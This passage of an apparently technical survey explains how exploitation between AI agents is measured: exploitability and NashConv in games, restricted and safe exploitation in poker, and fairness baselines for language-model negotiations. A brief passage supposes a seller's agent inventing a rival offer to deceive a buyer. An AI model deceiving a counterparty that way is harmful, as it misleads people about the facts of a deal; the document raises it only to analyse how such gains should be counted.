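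The 2022 method of Marris, Lanctot and colleagues is the easiest to adapt, because its formula works with any distribution of opponents. They describe a setting that gradually shifts this distribution from an equilibrium, where W has no weight, to a uniform distribution, where W has the same weight as every other agent. They introduced it mainly to avoid numerical problems, but it would also make the ratings reflect how agents play against weak opponents. If W had half the weight and the equilibrium mix the other half, R's rating would be $4 and P's and Q's would be $1 each.

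Weighting all opponents equally brings back the problem with copies. Weighting each opponent by its share of users would avoid this, because a new copy would only split the existing users between two identical agents. Both methods require results from matches between strong and weak agents, and a table that covers only the leading models has no column for W.

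## Exploitability and distance from equilibrium

Unlike the ratings in the last two sections, exploitability doesn't depend on which agents are in the pool, because it measures how a strategy performs against its worst-case opponent. This makes it useful when someone can't predict which agents theirs will meet, provided that researchers can find that opponent. A later section explains how they do so in large games.

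### The formulas

As before, u(A,B) is what A wins from B per round on average. The value of the game, v, is what A would win if both sides played an equilibrium. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game as

e(A) = v − min u(A,B),

where the minimum covers every strategy B that the opponent could use.

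A player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper, because that opponent wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties the rest. No other opponent does better and v is zero, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. This mixture is the same as playing rock in a quarter of the rounds and mixing evenly in the others, so it is a quarter as exploitable as always playing rock.

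NashConv applies to a whole set of strategies, one per player. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others stay put. For two players in a zero-sum game, that is

NashConv(A,B) = [max u(A′,B) − u(A,B)] + [u(A,B) − min u(A,B′)].

The first and second brackets are the gains available to the first and second players, respectively. The actual result, u(A,B), cancels out, leaving e(A) + e(B). If both players use the half-rock mixture, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5.

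The table gives the values for the three agents in the background section.

| Pair | First could gain | Second could gain | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper against paper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paper against rock | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Paper against even mixer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock against even mixer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even mixer against even mixer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both half-rock | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

NashConv measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, but not which player is winning. It is 2 both when paper draws with paper and when paper beats rock every round. In the third row, only the even mixer could gain by changing strategy, since switching to scissors would beat paper every round.

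Papers define exploitability differently. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the sum over both players, which it then divides by twice the range of payoffs. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) and *Student of Games* (2021) use it for the average. The half-rock pair scores 0.5 as a sum, 0.25 as an average and 0.125 on Nie and colleagues' normalised scale. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which definition each uses.

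### Distance in payoffs and distance in strategies

Exploitability and NashConv measure distance from equilibrium in payoffs. Researchers can also measure it in strategies, by comparing agents' move probabilities with those of the nearest equilibrium. Two strategies can be equally far from equilibrium by this second measure but differ in exploitability, even in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to play each move equally often. Suppose one player starts from this even mix and moves ten percentage points from paper to rock, while another moves ten points from rock to paper. Both are then equally far from the even mix, but the first player loses at most 0.1 a round on average, while the second loses 0.2 to an opponent who always plays scissors. The second player loses more because they play paper, which scissors beats, more often and rock, which beats scissors, less often.

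Strategy distance also ignores the stakes. Always playing paper is equally far from the even mix whether a round is worth a cent or $1,000. If the stake is exactly zero, every strategy is an equilibrium and the distance jumps to zero. Nie and colleagues prove more generally that, in two-player zero-sum games, changing each payoff by at most δ changes the NashConv of a fixed pair of strategies by at most 2δ, whereas the equilibrium that a standard solver returns can jump. This stability favours payoff distance in practice, because the payoffs in real interactions are usually estimates.

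A more serious problem arises when researchers infer strategies from how often an agent chose each action. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families play simple games for 50 rounds. They recorded each player's action frequencies and calculated

d = the shortest straight-line distance from the pair's frequencies to any equilibrium.

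One of the games was Matching Pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails and player A wins if the picks match. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, and the models' prompt included this fact.

In one set of runs, each model played a copy of itself and always chose the word to which it assigned the highest probability. The three larger models began alternating between heads and tails in step with their copies. Both sides chose heads half the time, so d was 0.000, a perfect score. But for two of the models, player A won all 50 rounds. Player B had the correct payoffs and could have won every round by switching out of step with player A, but it never did.

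Exploitability computed from these frequencies would also be zero. But the alternating rule has an exploitability of 1 per round, the worst possible, because anyone who spots it can win every time. A measure of exploitability for an agent that remembers earlier rounds therefore has to account for how the agent responds to them.

This was an extreme test, because always choosing the most likely word rules out random play. But when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos let the models sample words according to their probabilities, the larger ones still alternated much of the time, and payoffs were lopsided although d stayed low. A model's 50–0 win against its own copy also shows that one agent can take everything from another without being more capable.

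Bigger models also did not reliably play closer to equilibrium. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral action labels. Qwen2.5-72B came within 0.1 of an equilibrium in 42% of the games, while Llama-3-70B never did and the much smaller Llama-3-8B did in 8%. All four models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

Researchers can ask a model to write down its probabilities instead of inferring its strategy from play. Nie and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and counted a success if the best of four answers had an exploitability below 0.10. The model succeeded on all the textbook games, but on only 34% of unnamed games with two actions per player and 2% of those with five. After training on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded on 61% of the five-action games. These figures measure the strategy a model writes down,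 but a model that writes down an even mix might still alternate between actions when it plays.

### Why low exploitability is safe in two-player zero-sum games

The background section gave a lower bound on A's winnings for games in which v is zero. For any two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee is

u(A,B) ≥ v − e(A).

If A's exploitability is 0.02, A will average no worse than 0.02 below the value of the game, v, even against an opponent who has studied it for years. The value v is the right benchmark because, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that one player can guarantee is exactly what the other player can hold them to. No strategy could therefore guarantee A more than v.

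It also doesn't matter which equilibrium each player has learned. Suppose A's strategy comes from one equilibrium and B's from another. A's strategy guarantees A at least v and B's strategy holds A to at most v, so A gets exactly v. Johanson and colleagues formally state that in a zero-sum game, pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium.

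In some games, one seat has an advantage, so v isn't zero, but the advantage cancels out if the players take turns in each seat. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) concludes that a player who follows an equilibrium in both seats can't lose on average. But it can take many games for results to reflect the average. In the form of poker that Johanson and colleagues studied, a typical player with an edge of a hundredth of a bet per hand would need more than a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

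### Where the guarantee fails

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In one such game, each player chooses left or right, and a player who ends up alone on one side pays $1 to each of the others. If all three choose left, nobody can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium with a NashConv of zero. All three choosing right is another equilibrium. A player who has learned to choose left loses $2 every round against two players who have learned to choose right.

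A third equilibrium, in which everybody chooses at random, is no safer. If two players always choose right and the third tosses a coin, the third is alone half the time and loses $1 a round on average. No strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss, because the other two can always both choose the side that the third player chooses less often. They could do this without colluding, since two copies of the same model might both default to right.

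*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes that, outside two-player zero-sum games, it normally makes sense to call only a full set of strategies, one for each player, an equilibrium, and not a single player's strategy. Jeary and Turrini (2023) say in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that it is an open question which strategy should count as optimal, even in very small zero-sum games with more than two players.

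The same difficulty arises in two-player games that are general-sum, such as the one between the two drivers on a narrow road. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go out together. If both choose opera, A gets 2 and B gets 1. If both choose football, A gets 1 and B gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both choosing opera is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing football, but in one run, two copies of Qwen2.5-32B switched between the two options out of step and earned nothing in any of the 50 rounds.

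Two players can reach an equilibrium and still share the gains very unevenly. In eleven of the twelve pairings between different models, the two mostly settled on opera, whichever model was in seat A. Player A therefore earned about twice as much as player B, even though NashConv was close to zero. The advantage came from the seat or from opera being listed first, but the experiment couldn't show which.

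The desk sale from the background section shows how serious this is for bargaining. Suppose the buyer and seller each write down a price, and the sale goes ahead only if the prices match. Then any price between $60 and $100 is an equilibrium, because if either player changes their price while the other doesn't, the sale fails. At $95, the seller takes $35 of the $40 surplus, and NashConv is still zero. Worst-case exploitability doesn't help either, because the worst possible buyer refuses every offer. A seller who never goes below $60 therefore has a worst-case gain of zero, however well they negotiate.

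Some equilibria leave every player worse off than another outcome would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos asked models to answer without any reasoning, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves. They scored the maximum distance from equilibrium, 2.00, and earned 3 a round. Llama-3-8B nearly always defected, so it scored close to zero and earned about 1. Ranking the models by closeness to equilibrium would put the model that earned the least first.

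The larger models could be exploited in principle, but they limited the damage by defecting soon after Llama-3-8B defected against them. Their cooperation also depended heavily on wording, and it broke down when the actions were called Circle and Square, even though the payoffs had the same structure. So the distance from equilibrium measured in one version of a game may not carry over to a version with different labels.

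### Profiting from weak opponents

As the even mixer showed, an agent that can't lose isn't necessarily good at winning. Equilibrium strategies can do better in games more complex than rock-paper-scissors, where some mistakes lose money even against an opponent who isn't trying to punish them. But these strategies often miss most of the possible profit.

Johanson and colleagues measured how much less a near-equilibrium program wins from a weak opponent than a best response does in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Their program, CFR5, won 93 millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet size) per hand from an opponent called A60. A best response to A60, estimated from its play, won 2,170, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

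The best response to A60 lost to all seven other programs in the test, including A80, a failed design that beat it by 701 millibets per hand. Best responses to other programs were just as fragile. The one built to beat A80 lost 557 millibets per hand to A60, the weakest program in the group, which CFR5 beat comfortably. An agent can therefore exploit one weak opponent very well and still lose heavily to another.

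### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues' solution prepares the agent for an opponent who probably, but not certainly, behaves as expected. They modify the game so that, with probability p, the opponent must use a fixed strategy M, the agent's model of that opponent. Otherwise, the opponent can play however they like. The agent can't see which case applies. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a restricted Nash response.

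Ignoring a constant, this strategy maximises

p × u(A,M) − (1 − p) × e(A).

The first term rewards profit against the expected opponent and the second penalises exploitability. If p is 0, the agent plays an ordinary equilibrium, and if p is 1, it plays a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy wins more from the expected opponent than a restricted Nash response does without being more exploitable. If one did, it would also score higher in the formula.

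Suppose the agent expects an opponent who always plays rock. The formula then gives the following strategies.

| Restricted Nash response | Value of p | Wins from always-rock | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | Below 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always paper | Above 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the maximum profit with a third of the maximum exploitability. Plotted against exploitability, profit rises steeply from the even mix to the middle strategy, then more gradually from there to always playing paper. Johanson and colleagues found the same kind of curve in poker, where giving up a little profit made the agent far less exploitable.

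They then built restricted responses with an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand, measured in a simplified version of the game. The table shows winnings in the full game, in millibets per hand. The last two columns give each counter-strategy's average against all eight programs.

| Target | CFR5 wins | Restricted response wins | Best response wins | Restricted response, average | Best response, average |
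|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 | 46 | −148 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 | 57 | −14 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 | 54 | 2 |

CFR5 averaged 56 against the same programs. Against A60, the restricted response won about six times as much as CFR5 but only about a quarter as much as the best response. It fell short of the best response by much less against the stronger programs, which were less exploitable.

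In a further test, Johanson and colleagues gave an agent four restricted responses and let it choose among them as it played. The agent won more than CFR5 did against two programs that none of the four responses had been built to beat. A similar agent with four best responses did badly. At least in poker, then, restricted responses seem to exploit weaknesses that many players share.

How much an agent should limit its exploitation of opponents depends on whether they can retaliate. A trading firm whose agent meets thousands of identical opponents that never adapt has little reason to limit the agent's exploitability, and could use a best response to them. The trade-off between exploiting opponents and being exploitable protects weak agents only if the stronger agent might have misjudged them or might meet a more dangerous opponent.

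Versions of this approach exist for general-sum games. Damer and Gini propose one for two players that accounts for the agent's confidence in its prediction and how much risk it will accept. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) presents its solution concept as a generalisation of restricted Nash responses to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. Neither removes the difficulty in the desk example, where a buyer can always hold the seller's payoff to zero by walking away.

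### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response always carries some risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows how an agent can exploit opponents in a repeated game while keeping its expected overall payoff at or above the value of the game. The agent risks only what it has already won from the opponent's mistakes.

As Jeary and Turrini explain, an opponent gives the agent a gift by using a strategy that isn't a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium strategies, because the agent could then earn more than v at no risk. The agent keeps a running total, k, which starts at zero. In one version, it works out a best response to its model of the opponent before each round, and plays it only if that strategy's exploitability is no more than k. Otherwise, it plays its equilibrium strategy. After the round, the agent adds its expected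 payoff minus v to k. If it saw only part of what the opponent would have done, as in poker, it assumes the worst about the rest.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy breaks even against the even mix. Even if an opponent played rock a thousand times in a row, k would still be zero, so the agent could never safely switch to paper. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that safe exploitation was always impossible.

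It becomes possible if the rules add a fourth move, pass, which loses to the other three. Suppose the opponent passes once while the agent is mixing evenly. The agent wins 1, and k rises to 1. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, so if the agent expects rock, it can now play paper for a round. If the opponent does play rock, k rises to 2 and the agent can play paper again. If the opponent plays scissors instead, k falls back to zero and the agent returns to the even mix, with no net loss.

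The original method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. The agent can then exploit opponents without lowering its worst-case payoff, although that payoff may already be poor. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also loosens the standard, on the grounds that strategies for complex games tend to be somewhat exploitable anyway.

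*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) instead gives the agent a fixed allowance. Every strategy it uses, including those it tries only to learn about the opponent, must have a worst-case payoff within a set amount of a certified starting strategy's. The agent can therefore start exploiting an opponent before it has received any gifts. But the allowance applies to each strategy separately, so an agent facing an opponent who sets a trap could lose the full amount in game after game, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent would stop taking risks as soon as k ran out.

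## How to count what a stronger agent takes

To test whether ratings or exploitability predict exploitation, researchers also have to measure how much one agent took from another. In a negotiation, where both sides usually gain, they first have to choose a fairness baseline.

The desk from the background section is worth $100 to the buyer and $60 to the seller. Suppose the seller's agent is stronger and sells the desk for $90. The seller gains $30 and the buyer gains $10, so the seller gets three-quarters of the $40 surplus. Whether that counts as exploitation, and how much, depends on the baseline.

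### Even splits and the Nash bargaining solution

The simplest baseline is an even split. If a seller would accept as little as $60 and a buyer would pay up to $100, each gains $20 at a price of $80, so a seller who gets $90 has taken $10 more than an even share. Bargainers can reach an even split without caring about fairness. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, bargainers who choose how tough to be end up at 50–50, because whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

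Even splits are harder to define when agents divide objects instead of money. Suppose one agent values a camera at 6 points and a tent at 4, while another values the camera at 9 and the tent at 1. No division of the two objects gives both agents the same score, and a point may not mean the same thing to each of them.

The Nash bargaining solution, which Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* in 1950, avoids both difficulties. It selects the outcome that maximises

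(u(A) − d(A)) × (u(B) − d(B)),

where u is what an agent gets from the deal and d is what it would get without one. If the first agent takes the tent and the second the camera, the product is 4 × 9 = 36. The opposite division gives only 6 × 1 = 6. The second agent's score of 9 against 4 is therefore no sign of exploitation. Doubling all of one agent's points would double every product, so the choice would stay the same.

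For the desk, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p), where p is the price. It is 400 at $80 and 300 at $90. The Nash price is $80, the same as the even split, as long as neither side has an alternative or both have equally good ones. But if another buyer has offered the seller $80, the seller can gain $20 without this deal. The product becomes (p − 80)(100 − p), which is largest at $90, so by that baseline a seller who gets $90 hasn't exploited the buyer.

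A weighted version raises one side's gain to the power w and the other's to the power 1 − w. In the desk sale without outside offers, a seller with weight w gets a share w of the surplus. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) derives the weights from the bargainers' Weber constants, which describe how large a change must be before a person notices it. Weights that reflected bargaining skill would hide the stronger agent's advantage. For example, a weight of three-quarters for the seller would make $90 the fair price, so a stronger seller who got $90 would appear to have taken nothing extra.

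### Sharing the cost of a joint project

Agents may also negotiate over who pays for something they will all use. Lindahl cost sharing, named after the economist Erik Lindahl, charges each participant

q × b(q),

where q is the size of the project and b(q) is how much that participant values one more unit at that size. The right size is the one at which these values add up to the cost of one more unit.

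Suppose two firms on a private road hire a snowplough at $90 an hour. The first hour is worth $80 to the larger firm and $40 to the smaller, so neither would hire it alone. The value of extra time falls steadily, reaching $60 and $30 an hour after ten hours. Together these equal the hourly price, so the firms should stop there. The larger firm pays $60 an hour and the smaller pays $30, or $600 and $300 in total. The ten hours are worth $700 and $350 to them, so they gain $100 and $50.

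An even split of the $150 surplus would give each firm $75, so the smaller firm would pay $275. If the larger firm's agent gets the smaller firm to pay $340, it has taken $40 too much by Lindahl's rule and $65 too much by an even split.

Applying Lindahl's rule requires knowing what the project is worth to each participant, and participants can lower their bills by understating that value. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning the values themselves, but someone checking a real negotiation can't do that.

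### What bargaining theory predicts

Another possible baseline is the equilibrium of the bargaining game. In the price-matching game from the previous section, every price from $60 to $100 is an equilibrium, so the equilibrium can't serve as a baseline there. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied players who take turns making offers and lose something by waiting.

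Suppose the surplus shrinks to a fraction f of its size with every round, and let x be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. A player who rejects an offer can make the next one and get x, which is worth fx today. The first proposer therefore has to offer fx and keeps 1 − fx. Hence x = 1 − fx, or

x = 1/(1 + f).

If f is 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%, and a seller who goes first should sell the desk for $81.05.

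Differences in patience can make the equilibrium very unequal. If each round of delay leaves the seller with 90% of their gain but the buyer with 40%, a seller who goes first gets about 94% of the surplus, and the price is $97.50. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for every round. If the first proposer has the lower cost, that player gets the whole surplus, however small the difference. A seller in that position sells the desk for $100 in equilibrium, so one who accepts $90 gets $10 less.

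An equilibrium baseline therefore measures whether an agent did better than its position warranted, though the position may be unfair. But if the baseline ignores position, an agent can get credit for an advantage it was given. Liang and Xu told both agents how patient each side was. These patience settings accounted for 90% of the variation in surplus shares that their experimental design produced. They also point out that an owner can instruct an agent to bargain more patiently than the owner's real costs of delay justify. The resulting gain counts as fair if the baseline is computed from the instructions, and as an excess if it is computed from the real costs.

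### What equally strong agents would agree on

Researchers can also find a baseline experimentally by having two equally strong agents negotiate the same sale. If they settle at $84, the seller's stronger agent got $6 more than an equal would have. The other $4 of its $10 gain arises even without a gap in strength, perhaps because the agents concede more when buying than when selling.

Such tendencies are common among language models. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. With these shares, the desk would sell for $84, $80 and $72. A sale at $90 would then exceed the baseline by $6, $10 or $18, depending on which company's models were used to set the baseline.

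The measured loss also depends on which of the two agents researchers pair with its own copy as a baseline. In one of Liang and Xu's pairings, GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which got 35.2% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 got 2.7 percentage points more when it bought from its own copy, and GPT-5-mini got 6.7 points more when it bought from its own copy. An even split would have given the buyer 14.8 points more. The comparison with GPT-5.2 shows what the buyer's owner would gain by upgrading the agent, and the comparison with GPT-5-mini shows what the owner loses because the seller's agent is stronger.

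The table applies the baselines to the desk sale at $90.

| Baseline | Baseline price | Seller's excess at $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split, or Nash solution with equal outside options | $80 | $10 |
| Nash solution, seller has another offer of $80 | $90 | $0 |
| Two equally strong agents | $84 | $6 |
| Equilibrium, both keep 90% per round, seller goes first | $81.05 | $8.95 |
| Equilibrium, seller keeps 90% and buyer 40%, seller goes first | $97.50 | −$7.50 |

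Changing the baseline by the same amount for every pair doesn't change which agents appear most exploited. If researchers replace $80 with $84, each excess falls by $4, so a rating that predicted the excess before will predict it equally well. The order can change when each pair has its own baseline. For example, one buyer's agent might pay $90 and another $88. If two copies of the first would settle at $84 and two copies of the second at $72, the excesses are $6 and $16, so the buyer who paid less is more exploited.

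### The exploitation index

Zhang and colleagues use an exploitation index to test whether stronger models get more than their fair share in three negotiation games. The index compares outcomes with a baseline chosen for each game. The baseline is the Nash bargaining solution for allocating items and negotiating a diplomatic accord, and Lindahl cost sharing for participatory budgeting, in which agents jointly choose which projects to fund.

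Raw excesses are hard to compare between games with different stakes. Dividing the excess by the surplus helps. For the desk with a baseline of $80, this gives $10/$40, or 25%. But the result still depends on which baseline is used. If the larger firm in the snowplough example gains $100 of the $150, its excess is zero by Lindahl's rule and 17% of the surplus by the Nash solution. Comparisons between models within one game are therefore more reliable than comparisons between a game with a Nash baseline and one with a Lindahl baseline.

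### Errors, larger gains and better positions

A weaker agent can do badly even if the stronger one hasn't exploited it. Suppose the buyer's agent ignores its $100 limit and offers $105 for the desk. The seller gains $45, $25 more than under an even split, but the seller's agent needed no skill to accept.

Liang and Xu instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money. The weakest tier of models still accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and 0.0% for the strongest. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so a gap in strength can't explain these mistakes. Researchers can measure how often a weak agent makes such mistakes against its own copy, then count only the additional mistakes it makes against a stronger opponent.

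Delay can also leave an agent below its baseline without benefiting anyone. If both sides lose 10% of their gain per round and agree on $80 in the third round, each gains $16.20 instead of $20. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compares language models' results in auctions, markets and public goods games with computed equilibria, and tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The opponent tests are needed because a result below equilibrium could come from an agent's own mistakes, and is evidence of exploitation only if somebody else gained what the agent lost.

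Cases where the joint gain grows are harder to classify. The buyer with a van in the earlier example got $8 less than half of the enlarged surplus. But if an equally strong agent would have missed the delivery saving and settled at $80, the buyer ended up $2 better off. A single exploitation figure can't show both results, and this matters in practice because Zhang and colleagues found that joint gains and extraction rise together as models improve. Reporting the weaker side's gain in dollars next to its share of the surplus would show both.

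An agent's advantage may also come from its role. In Liang and Xu's matches between the strongest models of different companies, Google's model got 67% of the surplus as a buyer but only 48% as a seller. Its average over the two roles was 57.5%, which is 7.5 points above an even split, compared with 17 points as a buyer. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) has agents negotiate scenarios from an MBA course. It ranks them by the size of their payoffs, not just by who won, and corrects for asymmetries in the set-up.

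The baseline also depends on the seller's outside options. A seller with a real offer of $80 from another buyer could reasonably expect a higher price, even with a mediocre agent. If the agent invented the offer, the seller's true alternative is still no sale, so the baseline stays at $80 and the whole $10 counts as excess. If the agent found the other buyer itself, the choice to include that offer in the baseline depends on whether researchers want to measure the agent's bargaining skill or everything its owner gains by using it.

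### Whether hard bargaining is exploitation

Some would object that none of this is exploitation. Nash described bargaining as a situation where two people can collaborate for mutual benefit and neither can affect the other without the other's consent. The buyer who pays $90 still gains $10 and was free to refuse. On this view, the seller's agent did its job, and calling the result exploitation would condemn ordinary commerce too.

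The measure doesn't depend on the usual moral sense of the word, though that sense does invite that objection. An excess of $10 means the seller got $10 more, and the buyer $10 less, than under a stated baseline. A reader can accept the figure and still think the seller did nothing wrong.

Consent is also less clear when agents do the bargaining. The buyer agreed to let an agent negotiate, but may not have approved the price or known that the other side had a stronger agent. If the agent accepted a price above the buyer's limit, its acceptance is poor evidence that the buyer consented. The measure can't show whether people notice such losses.

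Measuring how far an agent exceeds a baseline doesn't show that it did anything wrong. A rule that penalised agents for exceeding the baseline would also need an argument that the weaker side is entitled to the baseline share. That argument would be easier to make if a seller's agent deceived the buyer about a rival offer than if it simply negotiated better.

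## Best responses computed in poker and other solvable games

Once an agent's strategy is fixed, finding its worst-case opponent becomes a one-player problem, because only the opponent still has decisions to make. In small games, a computer can solve that problem exactly. In larger games, researchers look for the best opponent they can find. That opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. Poker has the longest record of these calculations, and they often conflict with tournament results.

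### Walking the game tree

Suppose an agent and its opponent each put $1 into a pot. The agent gets a high or a low card with equal probability, and the opponent always has a middle card. The agent can either show its card at once or bet another $1, in which case the opponent must call or fold. The agent always bets with a high card and bluffs half the time with a low card.

To find the best response, a program goes through every way the game can end and calculates how likely each is under the agent's strategy. The agent bets with a high card in half of all deals and with a low card in a quarter. The opponent can't tell these cases apart, so it must make the same decision in both. Calling loses $2 in half of all deals and wins $2 in a quarter, an average loss of $0.50. Folding loses $1 in three-quarters of deals, an average loss of $0.75, so the best response is to call. In the remaining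 quarter of deals, the agent shows a low card and the opponent wins $1, which brings the agent's average win to $0.25. In equilibrium, the agent would bluff with a third of its low cards and win $0.33, so its exploitability is about $0.08.

In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) computed best responses for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, and a program that checked three billion a second would need ten years to visit them all. Their program goes through the public events, meaning the bets and the face-up cards, and handles all of a player's possible hands together. The agent can't see which of up to 1,326 hands its opponent holds, so the program can look up the agent's probabilities once for all of them. With this and other shortcuts, such as treating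 equivalent suits alike, the calculation takes just over a day on 72 processors.

### Tournament results and worst cases

Johanson and colleagues computed the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or milliblinds. (The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. In limit poker it equals the smaller bet size, so milliblinds are the same as the millibets in the earlier section on exploitability.)

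| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 (itself) | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, but it was more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean, which it barely beat. PULPO won the event that rewarded total winnings, although only Littlerock was more exploitable. PULPO was designed to accept a worse worst-case result in return for better results against weak opponents. The two columns are somewhat related, since Littlerock came last in both, but the differences in exploitability were far larger than most of the differences in match results. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds, and a strong professional aims to win at least 50.

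Most of these programs had solved a smaller version of the game, in which similar hands count as the same, and then used the solution in the full game. In two tests, as solving continued, exploitability in the full game fell quickly and then slowly rose, even though the strategy kept improving in the smaller game.

In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that two-player limit hold'em was "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when someone has found a strategy that guarantees the game's value from the start, and "essentially" allows for a small remaining error. Their program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds, less than a hundredth of the best figure from 2010. Reliably showing an edge of 10 milliblinds takes over a million hands, and the number of hands grows with the inverse square of the edge, so even a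 perfect opponent would need more than 100 million hands to show an edge over Cepheus.

### Local best response

In no-limit poker, players can bet any number of their chips, and the competition's version has over 10^160 decision points, too many to traverse. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) instead introduces local best response, an opponent that looks only one action ahead.

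This opponent has access to the agent's strategy. After each of the agent's actions, it updates the probability of every hand the agent might have. It then compares its own options on the assumption that, unless the agent folds at once, nobody will bet again. If it has nothing to call, a bet of size a is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [w(P + a) − (1 − w)a],

where P is the pot, f is the chance that the agent folds and w is the chance of winning if it doesn't. With 100 chips in the pot, a bet of 100, a 50% chance of a fold and a 30% chance of winning after a call, the bet is worth 45 chips. If checking would win the pot 40% of the time, it is worth 40, so the opponent bets.

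Because this opponent plays by the rules, it can't win more on average than a true best response. The table shows its winnings in milliblinds per hand against four competition programs when it could choose from a wide range of bet sizes. In the last column, it had to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Program | Free to bet in all rounds | Free to bet in last two rounds |
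|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

The opponent won more when it could not bet early, because its early bets came before it had much information about the agent's hand. Based on the first test alone, one would have concluded that Hyperborean 2013 might lose less than a player who always folds.

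Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where the margin in every match among the top three was less than 24 milliblinds per hand. Both programs lose more than four times as much to this simple opponent as they would by folding every hand. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition but loses more to this opponent, with losses reaching 4,020 milliblinds per hand with a smaller choice of bets. Lisý and Bowling take this as further evidence that exploitability and match results can diverge. However, these losses are only lower bounds on exploitability, so Act1 could still be more exploitable than Slumbot.

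Local best response can also miss a weakness. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but was built for only two bet sizes, pot-sized and all-in. When local best response was limited to the same bets, it lost 536 milliblinds per hand, although a full best response with those bets would have won 90. Local best response won 2,403 when it could use other bet sizes. So failing to find a weakness is poor evidence that an agent is safe, and an agent with low exploitability against a short list of moves may still be exploitable by moves outside it.

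### Learning a best response

Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, can also look for a best response. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) combined it with search. The exploiter uses the agent's strategy to infer which hidden cards the agent might have, looks ahead through possible continuations, and evaluates the resulting positions with a neural network. It needs no rules of thumb about poker.

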